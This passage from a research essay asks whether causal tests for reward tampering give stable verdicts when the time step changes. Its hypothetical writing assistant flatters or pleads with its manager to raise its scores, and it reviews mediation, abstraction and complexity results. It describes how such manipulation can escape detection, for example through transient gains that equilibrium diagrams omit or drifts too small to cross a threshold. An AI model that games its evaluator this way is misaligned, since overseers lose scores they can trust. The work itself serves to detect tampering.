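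*Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) uses an action's advantage per unit of time, as Baird did. *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026) looks for a way to learn a similar quantity from recorded single steps.

In *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions*, Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026) consider an agent that learns over repeated episodes of fixed length T, each divided into steps of length δ. Under their conditions, after k episodes the agent loses an amount of order δ/k at each step by choosing imperfectly. An episode has T/δ steps, so the loss per episode is of order T/k, regardless of the step length. The last column of the table is constant for a similar reason. The effect of each push is proportional to the step length, and the number of pushes is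 inversely proportional to it.

### Honest work also passes through the evaluator

A shorter step can also make honest work look like tampering. E covers whatever lasts from one step to the next and affects later scores. With a step of one day, the manager reads and scores a draft within the step, so only lasting changes such as leniency belong in E. With a step of one minute, the manager's memory of page one lasts into the next step and affects the score, so that memory belongs in E too.

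With a time step this short, every path from a draft to its score passes through the evaluator, because nobody can score a draft without reading it. The quantitative verdict would be that any draft, good or bad, gets its whole score through tampering. A path-specific objective that protected this E would hold the manager's impression at its default value. Every draft would then get the same score, and the assistant would have no reason to write well.

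An obvious repair is to split the evaluator into perception and standards, and to protect only the standards. Suppose the assistant can add a table of sources or a compliment to a draft. The sources improve the manager's impression of the draft by 2 points. They also show the manager what a well-sourced draft looks like, and the manager starts to give 1 more point for sourcing. The compliment makes the draft seem 1 point better and makes the manager 2 points more lenient. The score is the sum of the two effects:

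| Addition | Through the impression | Through the standards | Tampering if all of the evaluator counts | Tampering if only standards count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of sources | 2 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Compliment | 1 | 2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The split makes the two additions differ again. Under an objective that protects only the standards, the sources are worth 2 and the compliment 1, so the assistant prefers the sources. It would still add the compliment if the draft had room for both, because the 1 point from misleading the manager's perception counts as legitimate. The test also counts 1 point from the sources as tampering, although the manager has only learned something useful.

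Everitt and colleagues treat distorting observations as a separate kind of tampering. In a second gridworld, the reward program observes only four cells near the agent, and the agent can cover them with fake diamonds. They add a variable for the relationship between the real diamonds and what the program observes. Tampering then follows the path from the action through this variable to the observation and the reward. In the manager's case, such a variable would represent how well the manager's impression matches the draft's real quality. A compliment that distorts this match would follow a different path from the one good sources take.

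However, the agent changes this relationship innocently whenever it turns its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it goes beyond an "intended range of variation". They also consider an agent that holds a picture in front of the camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relationship to the world as a whole is unchanged. The picture counts as tampering only because they define the relationship by the features that matter for the task, here the diamonds. Both verdicts depend on a decision about what the designers intended, which the diagram's arrows don't show. A developer would have to make the same kind of decision about clear headings, which, like compliments, change how a draft comes across.

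The split is also hard to maintain when evaluators form their standards while judging. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine industry practitioners who graded a language model's outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but grading also helped them work out their criteria, and they sometimes went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports something similar in people and language models, but leaves open how much of it is a real change in criteria and how much is a response to the particular outputs.

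If the manager's criteria drift as they read the draft, a good table on page one may affect how they mark page two. This influence counts as legitimate when the diagram has one copy of E (the evaluator's standards) per draft, because it is part of the direct arrow from draft to score, but it counts as tampering when there is a copy of E after every page, because it then passes through E. A shorter step revealed the manager's hidden leniency in the pleading example in the same way.

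The equations in that example would fit honest teaching equally well. Let P be the assistant's effort to explain a new method, E the manager's grasp of the method, and R the running score. Explaining takes time from the work, so its direct effect on the score is negative. The manager's understanding grows with explanation and fades without it, and a manager who understands the method gives sound work a higher mark. A shorter step gives a more accurate measure of how much influence passes through E, but if the coefficients are the same, that measure is the same for teaching as for pleading.

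Some training methods rely on this kind of influence. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) addresses models that learn to praise their own answers, for example by calling their advice the most relevant, which often misleads the model that grades them. At each training step, the method compares the current model's answers with those of an earlier version, and another language model turns the differences into new criteria before the answers are scored. This brought improvements of up to 8 per cent over training on fixed rubrics alone. The method deliberately lets the agent's answers influence the standards, so a test that treated every path through the standards as tampering would include the mechanism that catches the self-praise. But an agent could also learn to write answers that lead to easy criteria, and the diagram would show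 that influence with the same arrows.

The split therefore prevents the test from classifying every score as illegitimate, but someone still has to decide which changes in the standards are acceptable. The gridworld has an explicit rule for this, but there is no such rule for people's preferences in general. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) observes that most research has tried to remove every incentive to influence the reward, while philosophers still debate which changes of preference are legitimate.

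### Causal structure that depends on the time scale

Perception and standards might also be separated by how fast they change. An impression of a draft forms in minutes, but a standard may last for months. Weinberger argues in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* that such differences in speed determine what a causal model of a system should look like.

The argument starts from Herbert Simon's idea of a near-decomposable system. The parts of such a system behave almost independently over short periods, and over long periods each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way. Simon's example is a building whose rooms are fairly well insulated and contain cubicles with thin partitions. Each room soon settles at its own temperature, almost regardless of the others. Much later, all the rooms reach the same temperature.

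Weinberger uses a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain to show what this means for causal arrows. In the short run, the depth of the water determines the pressure at the bottom, and the pressure and the size of the drain determine the outflow. If someone pours in a bucket of water, the outflow rises.

Once the tub has had time to settle, outflow must equal inflow, so the tap alone determines the outflow. The pressure must be whatever drives that much water through a drain of that size, and the depth must be whatever produces that pressure. The causal order at equilibrium is therefore outflow → pressure → depth, the reverse of the short-run order. The bucket makes no difference to the equilibrium outflow.

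An evaluator can behave like the tub. Suppose compliments raise a manager's warmth by 1 and keep it there, and the score is the manager's warmth minus the manager's strictness. The manager also tries to keep the average mark steady, so strictness rises at a rate equal to the score's excess over its usual level. Just after the compliments begin, this excess is 1. It then decays as e^−t, so the compliments have no lasting effect on the score.

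An equilibrium diagram of this evaluator correctly shows no path from the compliments to the settled score, so the graphical test would rule out any incentive to tamper. But an agent that maximises the sum of its rewards also benefits from the higher scores it gets while the manager is still adjusting. These add 1 unit to its total, the area under e^−t.

Weinberger also describes a model that combines the two time scales. The water's next depth depends on its present depth, but pressure and outflow adjust almost at once to the current depth, so at this scale they don't depend on their own earlier values. A modeller could separate standards from perception in the same way. If the step is long enough for the manager to finish reading and scoring a draft, but too short for the manager's standards to change much, the impression settles within the step and only the standards carry over to the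 next. E then contains only the standards, and the modeller has a reason to choose this step over a shorter one. But if the manager's standards drift from page to page, no step is both long enough for the manager to score a draft and short enough to keep the standards nearly fixed.

Modelling a system over a shorter time scale can also remove arrows. Weinberger takes an example from Simon and Nicholas Rescher in which rainfall affects the wheat harvest. Over a few years, a modeller can treat rainfall as independent of farming. Over a century, farming affects the climate, so the harvest affects the rainfall and the system has a loop. Leaving out this slow influence is an idealisation that works because the influence is tiny over a few years.

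The corresponding idealisation for an evaluator treats the manager's standards as fixed during one afternoon. The diagram for that afternoon has no arrow from the assistant's drafts to the standards, and so no tampering path. The idealisation becomes a mistake if the modeller copies this diagram 250 times to represent a year. If each afternoon's drafts add 0.01 to the manager's leniency and nothing wears off, a year's drafts add 2.5, but the long diagram still has no path for this effect. A modeller who drops arrows because their effects are negligible within a step is applying a fixed threshold to each act, with the same result as in the table of pushes.

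### Is the finest scale the true one?

Many readers will feel that the dependence on time scale belongs to the graphs rather than the causes, since the water in the tub moves the same way whichever graph anyone draws. A sufficiently detailed graph should then be free of it. The framework of Reisach and colleagues fits this view well. They assume an "atomic" causal graph, in which each variable refers to a single moment, and derive the graphs of coarser variables from it. In their example of sleep and caffeine, the graphs for a short period and a longer one have arrows in opposite directions, but both follow from the same atomic graph.

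Weinberger rejects this objection. Modellers build causal models from judgements about which variables are independent and which come from outside the system. If those judgements are relative to a time scale, so is any model built from them, and adding detail will not remove that relativity.

The objection seems right about the amount of influence. Weinberger's argument doesn't show that the one-step diagram's figure of zero for the evaluator's contribution to pleading is as good as the finer diagram's 0.271. A developer who wants to know how much reward passed through the manager's leniency should use the finer diagram's figure.

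A tampering verdict requires more than that amount. If time is continuous, there is no finest graph, because another moment lies between any two. A series of graphs can still have a limit, as it did for pleading, but only because the equations already had a variable called leniency. At the scale of the manager's nerve cells, no single variable corresponds to a standard, and someone would have to decide which patterns of activity count as one. People know a manager's standards from how the manager treats drafts over days or weeks. A developer who believes the finest scale shows the true causes would still have to define E using this slower scale.

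## Can a verdict be made independent of the time step?

Even if the developer has settled what counts as a standard, so that E means the manager's leniency at every time scale, the verdict on the pleading assistant still changes with the time step. This is because the part of its gain that bypasses the evaluator is positive with one step and negative with ten. Statisticians, psychologists and logicians have developed several methods that could reduce this dependence, though not with tampering in mind.

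### Judging stretches of real time

The simplest remedy is to set the time step to match the evaluator's schedule, which works for a reward model that a developer retrains every night. A manager who acts as the evaluator has no such schedule, but the developer can still decide how much real time to judge at once, such as one day of behaviour, and vary only the step within that period.

This solves the problem that a single act has less effect when the time step is shorter. If the assistant pushes throughout the first unit of time, it adds 0.243 to the score at time 2 through the manager's leniency, whether the modeller describes this as one long push or a hundred short ones. A threshold of 0.05 per unit of time flags it either way.

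Describing a whole stretch by a single number is harder, because the effect of pleading depends on when it happens. Pleading during the first half of that unit adds 0.132 and pleading during the second half adds 0.111, so the total time spent pleading does not determine the effect. A weighted sum of the kind Janzing and colleagues use would determine it, with the pleading at each moment weighted by ½τ²e^−τ, where τ is the time left before the final score.

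Using a fixed stretch of time does not correct the division of the effect, because leniency can still develop and raise the score between samples. The length of the stretch is also arbitrary. Small shifts in leniency can each stay below a daily threshold and still add up to a large shift over a year. Judging days, months and years separately would catch this, but someone would have to choose a threshold for each.

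### Holding the evaluator's whole course at its default

A definition that holds E at its default value at every moment contains no time step. Ryan and Hamaker use a press intervention, which does this. They calculate the resulting direct effect from the matrix of rates, M, by setting the links in the indirect route to zero and then taking the matrix exponential as before.

In the pleading system, this removes the link from pressure to leniency and the link from leniency to the score. Apart from the fading of each variable, only the direct harm of −0.5 remains. Call the matrix with just that entry N_D. Its square is zero, because no route has two such links, so over a horizon of 2 the exponential is

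e^−2·(I + 2N_D).

The entry from P to R is 2·(−0.5)·e^−2 = −0.135, the limit that the stepped diagrams approached.

Leniency would have stayed at zero without the pleading, so the default course is easy to state here. In general, the default course changes over time. *Causal mediation analysis for longitudinal and survival data in continuous time* (2025) therefore models treatments, mediators (intermediate variables) and outcomes as continuous functions of a patient's age. *Causal Mediation Analysis with a Time-Dependent Mediator* (2026) extends its definitions to continuous time by treating the mediator and the outcome as random curves.

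It matters that the course is continuous. *Transmission channels, dynamic mediation, and higher-order impulse responses* (2025) shows that, in economic models with dated steps, a mediator's contribution equals the effect of changing its values at every date up to a chosen one while the other variables keep their original values. If the dates are three months apart, the mediator can still move between them, as the manager's leniency did between samples.

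Holding a whole course fixed may not describe anything that someone could do. Aalen, Røysland and colleagues (2012), in *Causality, mediation and time*, raise this doubt about the drug combinations that treat HIV. These drugs greatly reduce the amount of virus in the blood, and some evidence suggests they also help patients in other ways. To measure these other effects by the usual definition, a doctor would have to give the drugs while keeping the virus at its untreated level. Aalen and colleagues can hardly imagine such an experiment, and they expect it would change the patient's condition so much that nobody could interpret the result.

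Whether a verdict can be made independent of the time step depends on the kind of evaluator. A developer can score an agent with a saved copy of the reward model, or with a series of copies that follows the default course. A manager listening to an assistant plead can't be copied. The closest substitute is to have a second manager, who never sees the pleas, score the same drafts. This resembles blinding in a drug trial, which Aalen and colleagues accept as a workable way to keep the placebo effect equal between groups. It measures the direct effect only if the two managers begin with the same standards and the first manager's leniency has not already changed the work, for instance by giving the assistant easier assignments.

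### Tracing the flow of influence

For cases where nobody could hold the mediator fixed, Aalen and colleagues propose instead treating direct and indirect effects as flows through a system left to run normally.

Their graphs have one node for each whole process, such as the manager's leniency over the entire period. Process X is "locally independent" of process Y if Y's past does not help to predict X's change in the next instant once we know the past of every process except Y. The graph has an arrow from Y to X whenever X is not locally independent of Y. In the pleading system the arrows run from P to E, from E to R and from P to R. They stay the same however often we sample, so the graphical verdict no longer depends on the time step.

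These graphs may contain loops. If the assistant pleads harder when its score falls, the graph gains an arrow from R back to P. A loop between processes still has an underlying order of events, unlike the loop between weekly averages, so a modeller can hold leniency at its default course and calculate everything else forward in time.

To measure the flows, Aalen and colleagues split the outcome into copies, one for each route. For the pleading assistant, this gives two running accounts:

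R_work′ = −0.5P − R_work

R_eval′ = E − R_eval

R_work and R_eval always add up to the real score. At time 2, R_work is −0.135 and R_eval is 0.271, the same split as before, but the manager's leniency has always had its natural value.

The method works only for linear systems, as its inventors acknowledge. If pleading raised the score only when the manager was already lenient, the score would contain a term like P·E, and the modeller would have no rule for assigning that term to one account. Pearl's direct and indirect effects also did not sum to the total effect in this case.

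Aalen and colleagues estimate such influences with dynamic path analysis. At each moment they draw an acyclic diagram whose last node is the outcome's next small change, and they let the strengths of the arrows vary over time. In a related analysis of 2,161 people with HIV in Switzerland, they used one month's values to predict the next month's changes. The amount of virus predicted changes in the number of immune cells, but not the reverse, which agrees with the known biology. The graph's arrows refer to instants, but the data came in monthly intervals, with laboratory tests about every three months. The estimated arrows include the effects of anything that happened between tests, so a graph estimated from records still depends on the time step.

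### Splitting the action

One can also divide the action itself, before it affects anything else. Didelez (2026), in *Why we Should Rethink Causal Mediation, and What to Do Instead*, recommends this because Pearl's definition combines values from two incompatible worlds, so no experiment can test the assumption that links them.

Separable effects, which Robins and Richardson proposed in 2011, avoid the problem. Didelez illustrates them with a new drug that works less well than hoped because a side effect makes patients skip doses. Suppose one ingredient fights the disease and another causes the side effect. Patients in an ordinary trial get both or neither, but a trial with four groups could also give each ingredient alone. Every patient would be in a single world, and the trial would show how much of the drug's effect comes from each ingredient.

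The two-draft example allows the same design. A compliment takes up space in the draft and also makes the manager more lenient. The developer could replace the compliment with filler of the same length, or send it in a separate message alongside a full draft. If the second draft is plain in every group, the rewards are:

| First draft | Compliment | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full content | None | 4 |
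| Content lost to filler | None | 3 |
| Full content | In a separate message | 10 |
| Content lost to the compliment | In the draft | 9 |

Losing the space lowers the total by 1 and the compliment raises it by 6, just as in the diagram with both copies of E, but here the developer does not have to measure leniency. Dropping E_2 changed the path-based verdict, but it does not change these four totals.

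The same is true of the pleading assistant. Let P_work be the part of the pressure that harms the work and P_eval the part that reaches the manager, so that only P_work does direct harm and E responds only to P_eval. In a stepped diagram, the arrow from P to the next R then becomes two arrows, with weights of −Δ/2 from P_work and Δ²/2 from P_eval, apart from the common factor, so hidden leniency can no longer cancel the harm. The paths add up to −0.135 for P_work and 0.271 for P_eval at every step length, including a single step of 2. The verdict is stable because the modeller separates the two influences before any time passes, and dropping later copies of E cannot move influence from one to the other.

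This is the only one of the remedies that lets a developer keep a coarse diagram and still get the right division. It works only if the split is believable. Didelez requires that the ingredient aimed at the outcome does not affect the mediator, and that the other ingredient affects the outcome only through the mediator. If the active ingredient causes the side effect, the treatment is not separable. Someone could still run a trial with all four groups, but ordinary data on the whole drug could not replace it.

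Many of a writing assistant's actions fail this test. A compliment can be sent in a separate message, but in a table of sources, the same words improve the draft and teach the manager to value sourcing. An excellent draft may also put the manager in a generous mood. The four-group comparison counts that influence as work because it starts on the task side, whereas the path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues would block it where it enters the evaluator.

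The verdict also depends on the time step if the developer has only records of undivided actions. *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis* (Mogensen, Aalen and Strohmaier, 2023) extends separable effects to a mediator that changes over time, and gives the conditions for estimating them from such records. Mogensen, Aalen and Strohmaier warn that measuring the mediator at intervals tends to understate its role, because the analysis can't attribute any effect to the mediator before the second measurement. They expect the error to be small in clinical trials, which measure patients often. A developer whose evaluator is a program can avoid the error by running all four groups.

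Hızlı, John and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Causal Mediation through a Point Process*, ask how much of the change in blood sugar after weight-loss surgery comes from eating differently. They split the treatment by letting the surgery start to affect diet at one time and the rest of the body's metabolism at another. Each effect is a curve over future time, and meals and blood readings can come at irregular times, so the model needs no regular time step. They point out that the assumptions behind the split can't be tested statistically.

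### Requiring the fine and coarse models to agree

Perhaps a developer could keep a coarse diagram after proving that it agrees with a finer one. Researchers call such a coarse model an abstraction of the detailed one. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) starts from the definition of an "exact transformation" by Rubenstein and colleagues (2017). It needs one rule for translating detailed states into coarse states and another for translating interventions. The transformation is exact if intervening in the detailed model and translating the result always gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention and applying it in the coarse model.

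Beckers and Halpern consider this too permissive. Choosing the two rules separately can hide important differences between the models, and so can a convenient choice of probabilities. In their stricter versions, the rule for states determines which interventions correspond, so some detailed interventions have no counterpart. One of their examples condenses 99 voters into three groups and keeps only each group's total, so it is unclear what changing one person's vote would mean in the coarse model. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes such changes as partial interventions on a coarse variable. Resetting the manager's leniency on Tuesday is a partial intervention on its weekly average.

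Models can agree in this way and still give different tampering verdicts. Rubenstein and colleagues list marginalisation among the uses of exact transformations. Removing E_2 from the two-draft example is an exact marginalisation, and it changed the verdict. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) reports the same problem for programs that classify photographs of faces. Being young has the same total effect on the prediction in every version of the causal model. All of this effect is direct if the model leaves out features such as grey hair and glasses, but the direct part can fall to zero if the model includes every visible feature that changes with age.

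Another listed use is to replace a process with its equilibrium. Applied to the manager who keeps the average mark steady, this omits the temporary gain that makes compliments worthwhile.

More recent definitions let a modeller state which question the two models should agree on. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) measures error separately for different levels of causal question. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) constructs a coarse model that agrees with the detailed one on every counterfactual question the coarse model can express. A path-specific effect is a counterfactual question, so this guarantee can cover the reward that passes through the retained copies of E, but not the reward that passes through leniency at any time, because the coarse model has no variable for that.

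Merging all the copies of E into one node would supply the variable. This works in the two-draft example with a plain second draft, where the division is again −1 and 6. But suppose the assistant decides whether to flatter in its second draft after seeing its first score. Then E_2 affects R_2, which affects A_2, which affects E_3. The merged node therefore lies on a loop, which restores the feedback that unrolling removed.

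*Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2025) defines when models with different time steps agree. Its example is an agent that needs eight hours to finish a task before a deadline. One model advances by a minute at each tick and the other by a second. The second model is "rescalably equivalent" to the first, with a coefficient of 60, if the observable variables have the same values at tick 60 of the second as at tick 1 of the first, at tick 120 as at tick 2, and so on. These values must also match after any intervention on those variables, with the intervention's timing converted in the same way. Gladyshev and colleagues stress that a modeller has to know how much real time each tick represents.

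This criterion accepts models of the pleading assistant that give opposite verdicts, although applying it here stretches the formal definition slightly, since that covers variables with finitely many values. The ten-step model reproduces the one-step model with a coefficient of 10. The two models agree on pressure, leniency and the score at both moments they share, even if someone resets one of these variables at those moments. Yet the part of the gain that doesn't pass through the evaluator is +0.135 in one model and −0.108 in the other. The criterion isn't meant to compare the intermediate steps. In another example, Gladyshev and colleagues replace a long chain of variables for a rock in flight with a single variable, and the two models still count as equivalent for questions about the throw and the bottle it breaks.

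So a developer who wants to rely on abstraction has to require agreement on the tampering question itself. One way to guarantee this agreement is the earlier condition that every path through the evaluator contains a retained copy of E.

Even then, the coarse model might not describe real actions correctly. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example where an accepted form of abstraction turns a model that predicts the effects of interventions correctly into one that predicts them incorrectly. Its remedy is to state which real actions count as which interventions. A manager, for example, would have to say what counts as "resetting leniency", perhaps a training session or a week away from the assistant. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) argues that requiring agreement about interventions is too strict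 in sciences where nobody can intervene. That is reasonable when the goal is only to discover which variables are related, but a tampering verdict needs this agreement because it is a claim about what would have happened if the evaluator had not changed.

### Trying a range of steps

A developer who can't meet any of these conditions can calculate the verdict at several step lengths and accept it only if it stays the same. Ryan and Hamaker plot their coefficients for every interval from zero to two hours. They also plot scores that rank symptoms as targets for treatment. The choice of target depends heavily on the interval, which a clinician who saw only the one-hour results would not know.

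The developer has to say what should stay the same when the time step changes. For the pleading assistant, the legitimate part is negative at four steps, at ten and in the limit. But under a rule that at most 0.25 of reward may pass through the evaluator, the assistant complies at ten steps, with 0.244, and breaks the rule in the limit, with 0.271.

A verdict that stays the same across step lengths can also be wrong. Suppose the developer follows the pleading assistant over a horizon of 12 units of time, samples it every 2 units, and then recalculates the model with longer steps of 3, 4 and 6. All four step lengths make pleading look like honest work, because the sign is wrong for every step longer than 1. A constant verdict is good evidence only if some of the steps tested are shorter than the time leniency takes to build up and affect a score. Thinning out old records can't supply those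 shorter steps, because it can only make the step longer.

The trend across steps is sometimes more informative than any single result. The legitimate part at horizon 2 was 0 with a step of 1 and −0.068 with a step of 0.5. Extending the line through these two points to a step of zero gives −0.135, which is the exact limit because the error here is proportional to the step. With feedback or a non-linear score, this method would give only an approximation, and a poor one if the steps were long.

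The range also has to exclude steps so short that honest work counts as tampering. If the manager's criteria change from page to page, no suitable steps are left and the rule gives no verdict. An auditor can report that result, but a developer training the assistant needs a score for each draft, and leaving out the doubtful cases would reward the assistant for influence that is hard to classify.

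## What does an unrolled diagram cost to solve and to estimate?

With n steps, the pleading assistant's diagram has n + 1 copies each of pressure, leniency and the score, so ten steps give 33 nodes. Halving the step length roughly doubles the number of nodes and arrows.

The probabilities also take little space to store. Suppose the diagram has ten copies each of the action, the draft, the evaluator state and the reward, and each node has two possible values. A table covering every combination of the 40 nodes' values would have more than a trillion entries. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, note that a diagram needs only one number for each combination of values that a node's parents can take. That comes to 190 numbers if the next draft depends on the current draft and action, the next evaluator state depends on the current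 draft, action and evaluator state, and the reward and action each depend on the current draft and evaluator state. If the same rules hold at every step, 22 numbers are enough.

The number of paths can grow much faster. The pleading system has only 55 paths from the first copy of pressure to the tenth-step score, because the score never affects leniency or pressure. If each of the three variables could affect the others, a path could pass through any of three nodes at each of the nine intermediate moments, which gives 3^9 = 19,683 paths. In general, k fully linked variables give k^(n−1) paths over n steps.

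Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, use Pearl's definition, which a program can apply in two passes without listing these paths. The first pass uses the default action and stores the resulting values. The second uses the new action but keeps the stored values on the excluded arrows. Each node's value already combines the influence of every path into it, so ten steps take about 66 function evaluations, however many paths there are. If the process is random, the program repeats both passes with many draws of the noise and averages the results.

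### Finding the agent's best policy

Those two passes assume a fixed policy. The definition of an instrumental control incentive refers to optimal policies, so a modeller may have to find a particular agent's optimal policy before checking whether the agent has such an incentive.

Solving an unrolled diagram is easy if the agent can see the whole state. The modeller starts at the last step, finds the best action in each state and records its value, then works backwards one step at a time, using the recorded values to choose earlier actions. Suppose a draft and a manager's leniency have ten levels each, which makes 100 states, and the agent has two actions. Each step then takes 100 × 2 × 100 = 20,000 multiplications, and ten steps take 200,000, although there are 2^1000 possible policies. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) reports that the time for such problems is polynomial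 in the numbers of states and actions, so it grows no faster than some fixed power of them.

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) consider processes described by a compact template for one step, as in an unrolled diagram. For these processes, even finding a nearly optimal policy is EXP-hard, so no method can always do it in time polynomial in the size of the template.

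If the manager's leniency is hidden, the agent does better by remembering earlier scores, because they contain clues about that leniency. After t observations with two possible values each, there are 2^t possible histories. A decision rule assigns one of two actions to each history, so there are 2^(2^t) rules, or 256 at the third step and over 4 billion at the fifth. The agent gains nothing by also remembering its past actions, because under a fixed policy the observations determine them.

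The agent can replace the history with a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state. The highest reward it can expect is then a piecewise linear function of the belief. According to *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015), each step backward in time can turn N linear pieces into U·N^Y, where U is the number of actions and Y the number of possible observations. With two actions and two observations, one piece can become 2, then 8, 128, 32,768 and more than 2 billion. Algorithms discard pieces that are never the best, so many real problems are easier to solve than these numbers suggest.

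The finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve it with a moderate amount of memory, but most researchers expect the worst cases to take exponential time. Nobody has proved that they must, so *Decision-Theoretic Planning* goes beyond the proved result when it calls the problem "exponentially hard". Finding a policy that is only close to the best is also hard. Lusena and colleagues show that unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a reward within a fixed fraction of the best. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs doesn't put the problem in a harder class if the evaluator updates by Bayes' rule and the reward takes moderate memory to compute. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) finds that, under these conditions, planning for an agent whose reward depends on an observer's beliefs is also PSPACE-complete.

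### Agents with limited memory

The modeller can shrink the search by assuming that the agent forgets. Lauritzen and Nilsson introduced limited-memory influence diagrams, in which a decision may depend on only a few earlier observations and choices. *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* (Khaled and Hansen, 2013) describes this as a trade-off between how good a strategy is and how hard it is to find.

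Forgetting can also make a problem harder. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) gives an example in which people in separate rooms take turns adding a ball to an urn or removing one. They cannot see the urn and do not know what the others did, and they win if the urn ends up empty. The diagram is a chain of urn states with one decision leading into each, so it is also the unrolled diagram of an agent that observes and remembers nothing.

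Mauá and colleagues prove that deciding whether any strategy's expected reward exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete for diagrams of this shape, even if no variable has more than three values. Checking a proposed strategy is easy, but unless P = NP, no fast method can always find one that exceeds the threshold. Their proof has to encode a list of numbers in the diagram, so it uses different rules at different steps. A process that follows the same rules throughout may be easier to solve.

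The same chain is easy to solve if everyone can see the urn. Earlier decisions don't matter to someone who knows the current state, so the modeller can drop them and work backwards from the end. Lauritzen and Nilsson's method finds the best strategy whenever the graph meets similar conditions. Otherwise, it only guarantees a strategy that can't be improved by changing a single decision rule.

The time and memory such methods need depend on treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. To calculate it, the modeller joins the parents of each node with lines, ignores the direction of the arrows, and adds lines until every loop of four or more nodes has a line between two nodes that aren't neighbours in the loop. The modeller chooses the added lines to make the largest fully connected group of nodes as small as possible, and the treewidth is one less than the size of that group.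 In an unrolled diagram with k variables per step and arrows only within a step or to the next one, the treewidth is at most 2k − 1, however many steps there are. A decision that draws on t earlier observations raises it to at least t, because joining the parents makes the decision and its observations a fully connected group of t + 1 nodes.

Low treewidth makes a given strategy quick to evaluate, but finding the best one can still be hard, as it is in the urn diagrams, which have a treewidth of only 2. *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (2012) shows that if the treewidth and the number of values per variable are both bounded, an algorithm can get as close to the best strategy as the modeller likes in polynomial time. It also shows that having many reward nodes does not change how the running time grows. But shortening the time step may increase the number of values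 each variable needs. For example, if leniency can move by only a tenth of a level per step, a model with whole levels can represent the change only as a one-in-ten chance of moving a full level.

A trained agent often uses the same neural network at every step, so one decision rule governs all its decision nodes. The best rule may then be a random one, which a modeller who considers only fixed choices would miss. Fox and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who cannot remember whether they have already passed the first of two exits. The driver gets 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second, and 1 for passing both. Always exiting yields 0 and never exiting yields 1, but exiting with probability 1/3 yields 4/3 on average.

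### How dependence spreads

Tracking hidden variables takes a lot of computation even when the agent's policy is known. Boyen and Koller (2013), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, study dynamic Bayesian networks, which are essentially unrolled diagrams without decisions or utilities. In their example, all the variables start out independent and few arrows connect them, yet no two are independent by the third time slice, or by the second if the modeller also observes a variable that depends on them. Describing the belief about the current state of ten two-valued variables takes ten probabilities if the variables are independent, but 1,023 once they all depend on one another.

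Boyen and Koller propose treating groups of variables as independent after each step. Each approximation introduces an error, but the randomness of the process makes old errors fade. They define a mixing rate γ, the smallest overlap between the next-step distributions of any two states, and prove that each step of the process multiplies the distance between the true and approximate beliefs by at most 1 − γ. If each approximation adds at most ε to that distance, the distance never exceeds ε/γ.

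How well this works for an evaluator depends on how its standards change. Suppose a manager switches between strict and lenient at random, at rates that add up to 1 per unit of time. For a time step Δ, γ = 1 − e^−Δ, so the limit on the error is 1.6ε for a step of 1 but about 100ε for a step of 0.01. The larger multiplier does no harm if ε shrinks as fast as the step, which is plausible because the variables have less time to become dependent. But in the two-draft example, each compliment made the manager permanently more lenient. Two different levels of leniency never lead to the same level under the same actions, so γ is zero and the error has no guaranteed limit.

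A modeller who needs only averages may not need the joint probabilities. *Sufficiency, Separability and Temporal Probabilistic Models* (2013) studies when separate distributions for some variables are enough to predict those same distributions one step later. In the two-draft example, average leniency after a draft equals average leniency before it plus the average amount of flattery, even if the two are dependent. Averages alone would not be enough if flattery affected only managers who were already lenient.

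### An evaluator with goals of its own

A manager may have a reason to be lenient, such as wanting the team to look good. The modeller can give the manager decision and utility nodes too, which makes the diagram a multi-agent influence diagram. Koller and Milch introduced these as an alternative to game trees. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) explain in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that a large diagram often splits into parts that can be solved separately, which can reduce computation exponentially.

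Fox and colleagues show that deciding whether the assistant can earn more than a given amount is NP-complete, even when treewidth is low and the manager's policy is fixed. If the agents forget things, there may be no equilibrium in which each randomises separately at each decision. Deciding whether one exists is NEXPTIME-hard, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

A tampering analysis can avoid much of this by treating the manager's responses as fixed rules, but it then leaves out the possibility that the manager sees through the flattery and changes strategy.

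### What experiments cannot identify

A developer who doesn't know the functions has to estimate effects from experiments. In a one-step diagram where A_1 affects the draft S_2 and the evaluator state E_2 separately, this is possible. The average reward for action a, with the evaluator as it would have been under the default ā, is the sum over all values s and e of

P(S_2 = s | do(a)) · P(E_2 = e | do(ā)) · E[R_2 | do(s, e)].

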